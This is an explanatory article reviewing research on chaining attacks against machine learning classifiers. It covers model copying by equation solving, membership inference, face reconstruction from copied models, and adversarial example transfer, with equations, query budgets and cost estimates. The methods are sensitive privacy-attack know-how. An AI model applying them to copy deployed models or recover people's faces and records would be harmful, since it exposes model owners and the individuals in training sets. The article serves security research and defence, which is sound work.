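# Chained attacks on machine learning models: from a copied model to recovered training data and adversarial examples

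## The attacks and how one can supply another

A chained attack on a machine learning model is a sequence of attacks in which the output of one supplies something the next one needs. An attacker might copy someone else's model, use the copy to recover images resembling the original model's training images, and then use the recovered images to prepare inputs that the original model gets wrong. Researchers have mostly studied such attacks one at a time, each with its own assumptions about what the attacker knows and has. Whether two attacks can be chained depends largely on those assumptions.

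### A deployed classifier and access to it

Most published privacy attacks target classifiers, as Rigaki and Garcia found in *A Survey of Privacy Attacks in Machine Learning* (2020). A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a patient record, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, often millions of numbers, which the owner sets by training the model on a set of labelled examples called the training set. During training, a program adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss, which measures how far the model's answers on those examples are from the correct ones.

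Many owners then put the trained model behind an online service. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) describes the services that Google and Amazon sold at the time. A customer uploaded data, and the service trained a model that anyone with access could query but nobody could download. Each query returned a vector of confidence scores, one per class, that added up to 1. The label is the class with the highest score. Below, f(x) is the label that the target model (the model under attack) gives an input x, and p(y | x) is its score for class y.

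An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. How much the attacker can do depends on the service, since some services return every score and others, such as some spam filters, return only the label. An attacker with white-box access also has the model's parameters. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey that organizes a field's definitions), Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) give the example of a model installed on customers' devices, where anyone with a device can inspect the model. They also describe intermediate, grey-box cases, such as an attacker who knows the model's architecture (its arrangement of layers) but not its parameters.

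Besides access to the model, most attacks use auxiliary data, meaning data the attacker already holds. Papers differ a good deal in how closely they assume these data resemble the training set. For example, it is much more generous to the attacker to assume photographs of the same people who are in the training set than photographs of other people.

### Copying a model: accuracy and fidelity

In model extraction, the attacker sends inputs to the target model, records the answers and usually trains a new model g on the resulting pairs. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separate two motives for doing so. A thief wants a model that does the job without paying for its development. An attacker on reconnaissance wants a stand-in on which to prepare further attacks. The two motives lead to different objectives:

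- accuracy: maximise Pr[g(x) = y], where y is the correct label;
- fidelity: maximise Pr[g(x) = f(x)], the share of test inputs on which the copied model and the target model agree.

Accuracy and fidelity conflict whenever the target makes mistakes. If the target labels 90% of test inputs correctly, a copy that labels every input correctly has a fidelity of only 90%, while a copy with perfect fidelity repeats every error. Fidelity usually matters more for a chained attack, because the next attack has to work on the target as it is, including its errors. The choice of test inputs also matters. Jagielski and colleagues point out that an attacker preparing adversarial examples cares about agreement on altered inputs, so high fidelity on ordinary photographs may not mean that the copy is good enough for that attack.

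Queries alone can never reveal the exact parameters of a typical neural network, because many different sets of parameters produce the same outputs. For example, multiplying the weights going into a neuron by a positive number and dividing the weights coming out by the same number leaves the network's outputs unchanged. At best, queries can yield a functionally equivalent copy g of the original model f, with g(x) = f(x) for every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues computed such copies directly for two-layer networks, but they also proved that some networks would require an exponential number of queries. Copies made by training also fall short because chance affects the training of both the original and the copy. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which fidelity reached at most 93.4%, even though the attacker had all the training data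 and the training settings.

### Membership inference and how to judge it

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the target model's training set. If the model concerns patients with one disease, learning that a person's record was in the set can reveal their diagnosis. Researchers define the task as a game in which a challenger trains a model, flips a coin to set b, and gives the attacker a record from the training set if b = 1 or a fresh record if b = 0. The attacker queries the model and guesses b, trying to maximise Pr[guess = b].

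The attacker can win this game because models tend to be more confident on records they were trained on. In the simplest attack, the attacker guesses "member" whenever the loss, −log p(y | x), is below some threshold. Shokri and colleagues introduced a more elaborate attack that uses shadow models. The attacker trains these models on their own data to imitate the target, and so knows which records each model was trained on. The attacker then trains a classifier to distinguish the shadow models' outputs on members from their outputs on non-members, and applies it to the target. Shokri and colleagues used many shadow models; *ML-Leaks* (2018) showed that one can be enough, and that the attacker need not know the target's structure. A shadow model has to treat members and non-members as the target does, whereas a copied model is trained on the target's answers and has to agree with it on each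 input. One model can sometimes fill both roles.

Early papers scored these attacks by the share of correct guesses on an even mix of members and non-members. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that this average hides whether an attack can identify anyone with confidence. The paper compares an attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on the rest with one that is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Both have the same average, but the second is practically useless because it identifies no one with confidence.

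Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members wrongly called members) and reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members correctly identified). Measuring attacks this way overturned earlier results. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the simple loss attack was right about 60% of the time. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it identified essentially no members, and of the 1% of records it rated most likely to be members, only 48% were. At the same false-positive rate, the method of Shokri and colleagues, re-implemented for comparison, found 0.3% of members, and Carlini and colleagues' own attack found 8.4%. Their attack uses shadow models trained with and without the record in question, and compares how likely the target model's confidence on that record would be in each case.

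Salem and colleagues still prefer an average measure for their proofs because it is easy to interpret and relates directly to differential privacy (a formal limit on how much one training record can change the probability of any outcome). But the newer measure has become standard for practical attacks, and *LeakBoost* (2026) uses it. It is particularly suited to chained attacks. When an attacker uses membership inference to select training records for a later step, a missed record does little harm, but every false positive contaminates that step's input.

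### Three things called reconstruction

Data reconstruction means producing training records, or records that resemble them, from a model. In general terms, the attacker wants a set D′ within a small distance ε of the real training set D. Papers use the term for three different results.

In the strictest sense, recovering training data means recovering an exact training record. In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022), the attacker knows every training record but one. The attacker trains shadow models on the known records plus various substitutes for the missing one. The attacker then trains a second network φ to turn a model's parameters θ into an estimate of the missing record z, minimising the error between φ(θ) and z. This attack is useful for finding the worst case, but few real attackers would know so much.

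Model inversion yields a likeness of a whole class. The attacker picks a class c and searches for the input that the model assigns to it most confidently:

minimise −log p(c | x) over x.

The search normally follows the model's gradients (the directions in which to change each pixel to lower the loss), so it needs white-box access. Shokri and colleagues stress that the result is not a training record. It resembles one mainly when a class contains one kind of thing, such as a single person's face. High confidence doesn't guarantee a likeness either. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared ten reconstruction attacks in *SoK* and produced images that look like random noise but still score above 0.9. Later methods restrict the search to the outputs of an image generator trained on auxiliary data. These images look much better, but some of their detail may come from the auxiliary data. To check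 this, Wen and colleagues swapped in a different auxiliary set. Quality dropped only moderately, so the attacked model does seem to contribute some of the detail.

The third result is a record inferred from gradients. Hospitals that train a model jointly, for example, may keep their patients' records private and share only the gradients computed from them. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, start from a random input x′ and label y′, compute the gradient these would produce, and adjust both until it matches the shared one:

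minimise ‖∇W(x′, y′) − ∇W‖² over x′ and y′,

where ∇W is the shared gradient. The recovered images were nearly identical to the originals. Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021), in *See through Gradients*, extended the approach to gradients averaged over 8 to 48 larger photographs. Striking as these results are, they have little bearing on an attacker who starts from queries. Copying a finished model gives the attacker the copy's gradients on inputs of the attacker's choice, but not the gradients that the owner computed on private records.

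A copied image classifier is therefore most likely to yield images that resemble its classes. Wen and colleagues compared ten attacks, including a gradient-based one, and none reproduced a training set exactly.

Two related attacks recover facts about the data instead of whole records. Attribute inference recovers a sensitive attribute of one record, such as a diagnosis, from the model's behaviour and the rest of the record. Property inference recovers a fact about the training set as a whole, such as the ratio of women to men among its patients.

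### Adversarial examples and transfer

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Starting from an input x that the model labels correctly, the attacker looks for a small change δ:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

With white-box access, an attacker can use gradients to find the input changes that raise the loss fastest. Without it, the attacker can make the adversarial example on another model and rely on transfer, which means that the example also works against the target. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) measured transfer as the number of inputs x for which f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), where f is the target model and δ is a perturbation computed on a different model.

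They trained several models of each type on separate portions of a set of handwritten digit images. Between logistic regression models, which are simple and close to linear, more than 94% of adversarial examples transferred. Between neural networks, at least 49% did. Transfer between different types varied much more. A decision tree, which classifies by a series of simple tests, misclassified 87.42% of the examples made on logistic regression, while a neural network misclassified only 0.82% of those made on one of the other types. The changes to the images were large, up to about 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 for the neural networks. Later work, described in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025), has found transfer between models with different architectures and training data, but the rate depends heavily on the pair of models. According to Jagielski and colleagues,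 more of the examples made on a copy work on the target when the copy has higher fidelity.

### What each attack needs and yields

*SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for adversaries who pool their results that matches the knowledge one attack yields with the knowledge another requires. The table adapts this matching and separates the three kinds of reconstruction.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it yields | What that can supply |
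|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Black-box access; inputs to send, preferably similar to the training data | A copied model | White-box access to a stand-in; a shadow model |
| Membership inference | The record in question; the target's output on it; often auxiliary data for shadow models | A verdict on whether the record was in the training set | Likely training records, for use as auxiliary data |
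| Reconstruction of an exact record by an informed attacker | White-box access; all the other training records | The missing record, or a close estimate | Auxiliary data |
| Reconstruction of a class likeness | Usually white-box access; often auxiliary data | Inputs typical of a class | Auxiliary data resembling the training set |
| Reconstruction from gradients | Parameters and gradients from the training process | Records close to the originals | Auxiliary data |
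| Attribute inference | Access to the model; part of a record; usually auxiliary data | A sensitive attribute; over many records, an estimate of how it is distributed | Guidance for choosing better auxiliary data |
| Property inference | Access to the model; auxiliary data with and without the property | A fact about the whole training set | Guidance for choosing better auxiliary data |
| Adversarial examples | White-box access to the target or a stand-in; starting inputs | Inputs that the model gets wrong | Informative queries for extraction |

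The central sequence combines three of the attacks in the table. An attacker with black-box access to an image classifier first queries it and trains a copy. Because the attacker has the copy's parameters, they can run a white-box reconstruction attack on it to obtain images typical of each class. The attacker then uses these images as starting inputs for adversarial examples, or as data to train a better stand-in for computing those examples. Finally, the attacker sends the adversarial examples to the target and relies on them to transfer.

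A chained attack can lose effectiveness at each step. White-box access to a copy can be less useful than white-box access to the target, because the copy has learned only from the target's answers to the attacker's queries. Wen and colleagues ran reconstruction attacks on both a copied model and the target itself. Several attacks, especially the stronger ones, did better on the target, and the gap widened on harder tasks. One extraction method in their study produced an accurate copy using queries it had generated itself, which looked nothing like the training images. Success in copying a model is therefore only weak evidence that an attacker can use the copy to reconstruct the target's training data.

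The order of the attacks can also vary. An attacker who already has the parameters can skip extraction, and Papernot and colleagues used a copied model to make adversarial examples without reconstructing any training data. The order can also be reversed, with reconstructed records used as queries to improve a copy. Adversarial examples can also serve as these queries, because they lie close to the boundaries between classes, where the target's answers are most informative. The attacks can also form a loop, in which membership inference picks out likely training records, these records improve the copy, and the improved copy serves as a better shadow model for the next round of membership inference.

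## Copying a face recognition model before reconstructing its training faces

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied a face recognition model and reconstructed faces from the copy. These are the first two steps of the central sequence, and they did not go on to make adversarial examples. They were interested in how many queries the attack needed, because earlier researchers had reconstructed faces from this model with black-box access, but only by sending it a very large number of queries.

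### Solving for a model's parameters

The copying method treats each answer from the target as an equation in the target's unknown parameters. The simplest case is logistic regression with two classes. The model has one weight for each of the d numbers in an input, plus a constant β, and gives the first class the probability

p(1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)),

where w·x is the sum of the input's numbers, each multiplied by its weight. An attacker who sends x and receives the probability can undo the outer function:

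w·x + β = log( p(1 | x) / (1 − p(1 | x)) ).

The attacker knows x and the whole right-hand side, so each answer gives a linear equation in w and β. Solving for all d + 1 unknowns takes d + 1 linearly independent queries, however many records the owner used for training. Tramèr and colleagues copied models of this kind with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and each copy gave the same label as its target on every input they tried. At Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per 1,000 queries, an attack would have cost less than ten cents.

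A model with k classes computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(i | x) = e^(w_i·x + β_i) / Σ_j e^(w_j·x + β_j).

Each query now returns k probabilities, and there are k(d + 1) unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues solved these systems by numerical search, adjusting trial parameters until they produced the probabilities the target had returned. This resembles ordinary training, except that the attacker fits the target's probabilities instead of the correct labels. For softmax models, the search can't get stuck on a poor solution if the attacker adds a standard penalty on large weights. With 530 queries, the researchers copied a 530-parameter model so well that the copy and the target agreed on every tested input. With half as many queries, fidelity on test data was still 99.96%.

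Neural networks were harder to copy, partly because the search can stop at a local optimum. A network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons had 2,225 parameters and took 11,125 queries to reach the same 99.96%. The researchers also tried equation solving on Amazon's live service, against models they had trained in their own accounts, and copied a ten-class digit classifier with 650 queries in 70 seconds.

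### Recovering 40 faces from the copy

The face model came from *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015). It was a softmax model trained on seven photographs of each of the 40 people in a public set of black-and-white photographs. Each person was one class, and each photograph had 92 × 112 = 10,304 pixels.

Fredrikson and colleagues used gradient-based model inversion, starting from a blank image and changing it in small steps to raise p(person | x). With access to the model's parameters, this took an average of 5.6 steps and 1.4 seconds per face. They then asked crowd workers to match each reconstruction to one of five photographs, or to answer that the person was not among them. The workers were right about 75% of the time, and when the person was among the five, they picked the right photograph in up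 to 87% of cases. Random guesses would have been correct just under 20% of the time.

An attacker without the parameters can estimate the same gradient by changing one pixel at a time and observing how the returned score changes. This takes about two queries per pixel, or roughly 20,600 for the whole image. Tramèr and colleagues counted that many queries for each face, which comes to about 800,000 for all 40.

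The researchers copied the model instead. It had 40 × 10,304 = 412,160 unknown weights, and they used 41,216 queries, one for every ten unknowns. Each answer contained 40 probabilities, of which 39 can vary independently, so the queries gave about 1.6 million equations, or nearly four per unknown. The researchers call the system under-determined, which is true only if each query counts as one equation. With nearly four equations per unknown, a good copy is not so surprising. The copy's probabilities differed from the target's by about 0.001 in total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences). The researchers saw no difference between the faces recovered from the copy and those recovered from the original, but they did not repeat the test with crowd workers.

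| Faces wanted | Queries, direct inversion | Queries, copying first | Time, direct inversion | Time, copying first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,600 | 41,216 | 24 minutes | about 11 hours |
| 2 | 41,200 | 41,216 | 48 minutes | about 11 hours |
| 3 | 61,800 | 41,216 | 72 minutes | about 11 hours |
| 40 | about 800,000 | 41,216 | 16 hours | about 11 hours |

Copying the model takes almost exactly as many queries as attacking two faces directly, so it saves queries from the third face onwards. For all 40 faces, it takes about a twentieth of the queries. The saving in time is much smaller. Solving the equations took 10 hours, and at 70 milliseconds each the queries would add about 48 minutes, so copying would become the faster option only at about 27 faces. But the solving happens on the attacker's own computer, where the model's owner can't see it. The attacker can also send all the queries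 in one batch, because none of them depends on an earlier answer, whereas in direct inversion the attacker has to wait for each set of answers before choosing the next queries.

These figures probably understate the advantage of copying. The 20,600 queries pay for a single estimate of the gradient, whereas Fredrikson and colleagues needed 5.6 steps on average. If a direct attack takes as many steps, it costs about 115,000 queries per face, and copying is cheaper even for one. The attacker could also copy the model with fewer queries. Dividing one person's probability by another's cancels the denominator of the softmax formula:

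log( p(i | x) / p(j | x) ) = (w_i − w_j)·x + β_i − β_j.

This difference is linear, and a softmax model's output depends only on such differences. So in principle, 10,305 queries would be enough to copy the face model if the service returned its probabilities with full precision.

### When the model contains its training data

Tramèr and colleagues also attacked a type of model for which copying and reconstruction are the same step. Kernel logistic regression replaces the score w_i·x + β_i with

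Σ_r α_i,r K(x, x_r) + β_i,

where each x_r is an actual training record and K measures how similar the input is to it. The model stores these records as part of its parameters. An attacker who solves for all the parameters therefore obtains training records, with no need for a separate inversion attack.

The researchers built one such model that stored 20 handwritten digits as 64-pixel images. They assumed that the attacker knew the number 20, and solved 50,000 equations in 1,490 unknowns, of which 1,280 were pixels of the stored images. They started from random noise because the attacker was supposed to know nothing about the training data. Several of the recovered images clearly resembled stored digits, but the paper shows only five of the 20 stored images, each next to the recovered image closest to it, and does not report how many of the 20 the attack recovered well.

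A real attacker would probably not know how many records the model stores. Guessing too high should do little harm, because the equations still have a correct solution in which the extra records have a weight of zero. The researchers tested a guess that was too low by attacking a second model as if it stored only ten records, when it actually stored all 1,257 of its training images. Each recovered image looked like the average of all the training images of one digit instead of matching an individual record.

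The researchers describe kernel logistic regression as less mainstream, and none of the commercial services they reviewed offered it. The result matters mainly for other models that contain training records. Kernel support vector machines also contain them, but they return no probabilities, so equation solving does not apply to them directly.

### How far the face result carries

The face recognition model was easy both to copy and to invert. A softmax model has no hidden layers, so each person's weights form a 92 × 112 grid that can be displayed as an image. Inversion follows a gradient equal to that person's weights minus an average of everyone's, so a copy with nearly the same weights as the original will reconstruct nearly the same faces.

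Inversion was less successful on the two deeper models that Fredrikson and colleagues tried. They estimated that the black-box version would take 50 to 80 days per face on these models. With full access to the parameters, inverting a network with one hidden layer of 3,000 neurons took about 21 minutes per face, but it produced only a faint outline of the features, and even a perfect copy would have yielded no more. Copying that network first might still be faster than the black-box attack, but it had about 31 million weights, 75 times as many as the softmax model, and Tramèr and colleagues did not attempt to copy it.

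Later researchers improved inversion with image generators trained on outside data. *The Secret Revealer*, a 2020 paper that took this approach, describes earlier attempts on neural networks as unconvincing. Generators have also reduced the number of queries that direct black-box attacks need. In *Exploring Model Inversion Attacks in the Black-box Setting*, Dionysiou, Vassiliades and Athanasopoulos (2023) trained a generator on public faces and then searched over the 20 numbers that control its output instead of over thousands of pixels. Their attack on a convolutional network, a type of neural network common in image recognition, took about 10,000 queries, compared with 244,306 for an earlier method. People could identify the recovered faces about 60% of the time on average. The twentyfold saving from copying is therefore relative to a crude, pixel-by-pixel attack. An attacker who has suitable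 public photographs may now need fewer queries to invert the model directly than to copy it first.

The result also depends on the service returning full confidence scores. When Tramèr and colleagues used labels alone, copying softmax models with more than 99.9% fidelity took about 100 queries per parameter. At that rate the face model would need roughly 41 million queries, some 50 times as many as attacking all 40 faces directly with scores. (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, in *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (2022), skip the copy and reconstruct from labels.)

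Rounding the scores gives much weaker protection against copying. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the copying of softmax models, and even with two decimal places the attack did far better than with labels only. Direct inversion seems more sensitive to rounding, probably because it relies on tiny differences between the scores of nearly identical images. When Fredrikson and colleagues rounded scores to the nearest 0.05, their black-box attack no longer produced a recognisable face. An owner who tests a rounding level only against direct inversion might therefore overlook an attacker who copies the model first. But nobody in either study tried copying the face model from rounded scores, so it is unknown how much rounding would stop the combined attack.

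Finally, each class in the face model was a single person, which is when reconstructing a class reveals the most. A model that sorts faces by age group would yield at best a typical face for each group. Some face recognition models have no classes for individual people, and *Inference Attacks Against Face Recognition Model without Classification Layers* (2024) treats attacks on them as a separate problem.

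### Exact copies of neural networks

Since 2016, researchers have extended equation solving from logistic regression to deeper networks. According to *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the main step came in 2020, when Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov argued that copying a network resembles breaking a cipher and gave a method for networks of any depth. This approach, called cryptanalytic extraction, aims to produce a functionally equivalent copy.

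Most of these attacks apply to networks built from ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The output F(x) of such a network is linear within each region of the input space, and its slope changes only where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker first searches for inputs at which this happens. At such an input x, the attacker takes small steps of size ε in a direction Δ and computes

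F(x + εΔ) + F(x − εΔ) − 2F(x).

This is zero wherever the network is linear. At a switching point of a first-layer neuron with weights a, it is proportional to |a·Δ|. By measuring it in enough directions, the attacker can solve for a, apart from its scale and sign, and then find the sign with further tests. After recovering a whole layer, the attacker can compute that layer's output and treat the next layer as if it were the first.

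The early attacks assumed that the attacker knew the architecture. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, removed this assumption for fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. They guess a layer's width and increase the guess by one at a time until a pattern in the equations shows that it is correct. The largest network in their published results classifies handwritten digits and has two hidden layers of 64 neurons, with about 55,000 parameters in total. Copying it took 44 minutes and about 8.4 million queries, or about 150 per parameter, compared with 0.1 per parameter for the face model. Liu and colleagues did the same for small convolutional networks, one of which took about 1.5 million queries and under three minutes. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction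 of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) covers networks with a different kind of neuron.

For a chained attack, an exact copy of the target is as good as white-box access to it. But Shen et al. and Liu et al. judged their attacks by the architecture and parameters they recovered, and did not try to reconstruct training data. The networks they attacked were also small. Dionysiou et al. class image models with 500,000 to 500 million parameters as medium complexity, and the largest network in Shen et al.'s results is about one-ninth the size of the low end of that range.

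Exact copying from labels alone is less mature. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) addressed attackers who see only labels, but their experiments also used the target's gradients, internal activations and true parameters. Even with this help, their copies of two CIFAR-10 classifiers agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of inputs. For two small artificial networks, agreement was 98.9% or higher, but they stress that such agreement does not prove an attacker has found the right parameters. This matters to an attacker who plans to run inversion on the copy, because inversion works on the parameters and not on the labels.

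Defences designed specifically against exact extraction are recent. Kurian and Aysu presented *Train to Defend* as the first, and in November 2026 *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* reported an attack that defeats it.

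## What a copied model retains of the original's training data

The face recognition model that Tramèr and colleagues copied in 2016 was so simple that its answers almost determined its weights. Copies of deeper models usually match the original less closely, and their weights may be very different. Such a copy isn't trained on the original's training records, so it can contain private data from them only if the original's answers revealed it.

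### The limit set by the answers

Let D be the owner's training set, A everything the attacker brings (data, pretrained models, random choices) and R the target's answers. The attacker computes the copy g from A and R alone. Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. According to the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, no computation on A and R can add information about D:

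I(D; g) ≤ I(D; A, R) = I(D; A) + I(D; R | A).

If the attacker's own data are independent of the training set, I(D; A) is zero, and the copy contains no more information about that set than the answers did. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) uses this argument to conclude that attacks on a copy can be no more powerful than attacks on the original. A differential privacy guarantee extends to copies for the same reason. But the argument depends on independence. If the attacker's own photographs include some of the owner's, the copy may reveal them, whatever the target answered.

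The limit is also loose. Suppose a service names one of 1,000 people and returns no scores. Each answer then carries at most log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits. An attack described below collects 12.66 million such answers, which could carry up to 16 megabytes, or about 16 kilobytes per person. An uncompressed colour photograph of the size used in that attack, 64 × 64 pixels, takes 12 kilobytes. The real answers surely carry far less information, because many of them are predictable, but this limit cannot rule out that a copy contains a likeness of everyone in the training set, so experiments are needed to find out.

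### Exact records from the actual weights

An attacker who steals the weights themselves does not face this limit. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) recovered recognisable training images using only the weights of small binary classifiers.

Their method relies on a theorem about where training ends up. Let Φ(θ; x) be the output of a network with weights θ, and let each training record x_i have a label y_i of +1 or −1. The theorem covers ReLU networks without bias terms after the first layer, trained by gradient descent in very small steps on the standard two-class loss. Once such a network fits all its training records, its weights keep growing, but their direction settles towards a stationary point of this problem:

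minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i Φ(θ; x_i) ≥ 1 for every i.

Stationary points of constrained problems satisfy a set of equations called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Here, the most useful of them is

θ = Σ_i λ_i y_i ∇_θ Φ(θ; x_i), with every λ_i ≥ 0.

The trained weights are a weighted sum of the network's gradients at its training records. The coefficient of record i, λ_i, is zero except for records on the margin, which are the ones closest to the boundary between the classes.

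The attacker knows θ and treats the records and coefficients as unknowns. Starting from random noise, the attacker adjusts them to minimise

‖θ − Σ_i λ_i y_i ∇_θ Φ(θ; x_i)‖²,

with penalties for negative coefficients and impossible pixel values. It is enough to have an upper bound on the number of records. There can easily be more equations than unknowns. One of the networks that Haim and colleagues attacked had about 4.1 million weights, whereas its 500 training images, taken from CIFAR-10, had 1.5 million pixel values between them.

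The attack produced slightly noisy versions of dozens of the 500 images, while ordinary model inversion on the same kind of network produced only blurry class images. But the conditions were favourable, because the researchers trained for a million passes over the data and used very small initial weights, which improved the results. Reconstruction became harder as the training set grew, and the researchers left convolutional networks to future work. They ran the attack 100 times with different settings, which gave 100,000 candidate images, and picked the best by comparing them with the real training images. An attacker without those images would need another way to choose.

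*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extends the method to more than two classes, still with images of at most 32 × 32 pixels. The equations may not single out the training set, however. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025), a theoretical analysis, defines a "KKT set" as any collection of inputs that solves the equations. The real training set is one such collection, and Haim and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees it is the only one.

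A copy trained on the original's answers need not satisfy these equations for the owner's records. Its weights come from gradients at the attacker's queries, so if similar equations held for the copy, solving them would recover only those queries. Even a functionally equivalent copy can fail to satisfy the equations, because its neurons may be scaled differently from the original's. The KKT condition holds only if, at each hidden neuron, the sum of the squared incoming weights equals the sum of the squared outgoing weights. An attacker who had recovered the exact network apart from this scaling could restore the balance, so the cryptanalytic copies described earlier might in principle support this attack. The studies that made those copies recovered the parameters but did not go on to recover training data.

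### Reconstructing faces from labels

A looser copy can still support inversion, which looks for likenesses of a class and needs only a model that responds to inputs much as the target does. Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*, tested this on face recognition models that returned a name and no scores. Their attack, LOKT, works as follows:

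1. The attacker gathers public photographs of people who are not in the training set.
2. The attacker trains a generator G, which turns random numbers z and a person's label y into a face, together with a discriminator, which learns to distinguish generated faces from the public photographs.
3. Throughout this training, the attacker sends the generated faces to the target. A classifier built on top of the discriminator learns to predict the target's labels, and the generator learns to make faces that this classifier assigns to the requested person.
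4. The attacker generates more faces, spends another 500,000 queries on labelling them, and trains either one or three new classifiers on the result.
5. The attacker runs white-box inversion on these classifiers, searching for a z that makes them confident that G(z, y) shows person y.

The classifiers in steps 3 and 4 are all copies of the target. The generator needs gradients to improve, and a label alone provides none, so the generator learns from the gradients of the classifier in step 3.

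The choice of queries greatly affected how often inversion succeeded. When the researchers had the target label the public photographs and trained a copy on them, 5.87% of reconstructions succeeded. Evening out the number of photographs per person raised this to 9.60%. With the generator and classifier from steps 2 and 3, the same inversion method reached 42.07%. The researchers attribute the poor results to an imbalance in which the target matched so few public photographs to some people that the copy learned little about them.

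A copy's confidence can stand in for the target's, even when the copy was trained only on the target's labels. Nguyen and colleagues found that images the copy was very confident about usually had high confidence under the target too. They attribute this to networks learning simple, common patterns first. Faces that clearly fit a person's pattern are easy for both models to classify, so both become confident about them.

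### Copying compared with a direct search

An attacker can also work from labels without making a copy. Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, introduced the first such attack, BREP-MI. It rests on the idea that the most typical image of a person lies far from the boundaries with other people. The attacker trains an image generator on public faces and samples from it until the target assigns an image to the right person. Around the random numbers z behind that image, the attacker picks N points at distance R, in random directions u_n, and has the target label the corresponding images. The attacker then moves away from the points that received a different label:

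z ← z − (α/N) Σ u_n, summed over those points only,

where α sets the step size. When all N points receive the right label, the attacker increases R by 30% and continues. The result is the centre of the largest sphere found.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the two attacks on the same targets. The table shows their results for one network architecture. An attack counts as successful if a separate classifier, trained on the same private photographs as the target, assigns the reconstruction to the right person.

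| Private faces | Public faces | BREP-MI | LOKT, classifier from step 3 | LOKT, three classifiers from step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 1,000 people | CelebA, other people | 73.9% | 81.0% | 93.9% |
| CelebA, 1,000 people | FFHQ | 43.0% | 43.3% | 62.1% |
| FaceScrub, 200 people | FaceScrub, other people | 40.2% | 45.7% | 58.6% |
| FaceScrub, 200 people | FFHQ | 37.3% | 44.5% | 53.7% |
| PubFig83, 50 people | PubFig83, other people | 55.6% | 74.8% | 80.0% |
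| PubFig83, 50 people | FFHQ | 72.8% | 85.6% | 94.4% |

No one appears in both the public and the private photographs, so anything specific to a person must have come through the target's labels. The public photographs still help by teaching the generator what faces look like. When they came from FFHQ, a separate collection, success on the CelebA model fell by a third to a half, depending on the attack. On the PubFig83 model, success rose with FFHQ, probably because PubFig83's own public portion covers just 33 people, too few to train a good generator.

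LOKT also outperformed BREP-MI against two target models trained to resist inversion, with success rates of about 60% and under 40% respectively. At a resolution of 128 × 128 pixels, LOKT reached 70.6% and BREP-MI 50.3%.

Whether copying the model first is cheaper depends on how many people's faces the attacker wants. LOKT took 12.66 million queries against a CelebA model, which would cost almost $13,000 at $0.001 per query, roughly the low end of commercial face recognition prices. Further reconstructions need no more queries, because the inversion runs entirely on the copies. BREP-MI attacks the model directly and needs new queries for every person. Kahla and colleagues report 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person, so LOKT's budget would cover direct attacks on roughly 800 to 1,270 people. Nguyen and colleagues give a higher count for BREP-MI, about 18 million queries for the same CelebA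 model, including those used to find starting images. On either count, an attacker who wants only one person's face is better off attacking the original model directly.

### Cheaper and poorer copies

More recent work needs far fewer queries, at least for services that return scores. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Head to Tail*, attacked publicly available models that recognise between 2,622 and 10,575 people. To make the copy, they queried the target with only 2,500 generated faces. They then took a face recognition model that someone else had trained on different people and retrained just its last two layers on the target's scores, giving extra weight to people who rarely appeared among the top ten scores. They ran white-box inversion on this copy and used the result as the starting point for a search on the target itself, which took another 1,000 queries per person.

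These copies were inaccurate. In one test, the target recognised 8,631 people, and the copy correctly identified only 8.9% of real photographs of them. Yet the full attack succeeded for 44% of the people attacked, about the same as an earlier black-box attack that used 80,000 queries per person. When the generated faces came from a generator trained on FFHQ, the copy's accuracy rose to 20.5% and the attack's success rate to 69%. A copy that misidentifies most photographs can evidently still point towards the right region of the generator's faces. But the final search relies on the target's own scores, so these results do not show how much the copy alone had retained.

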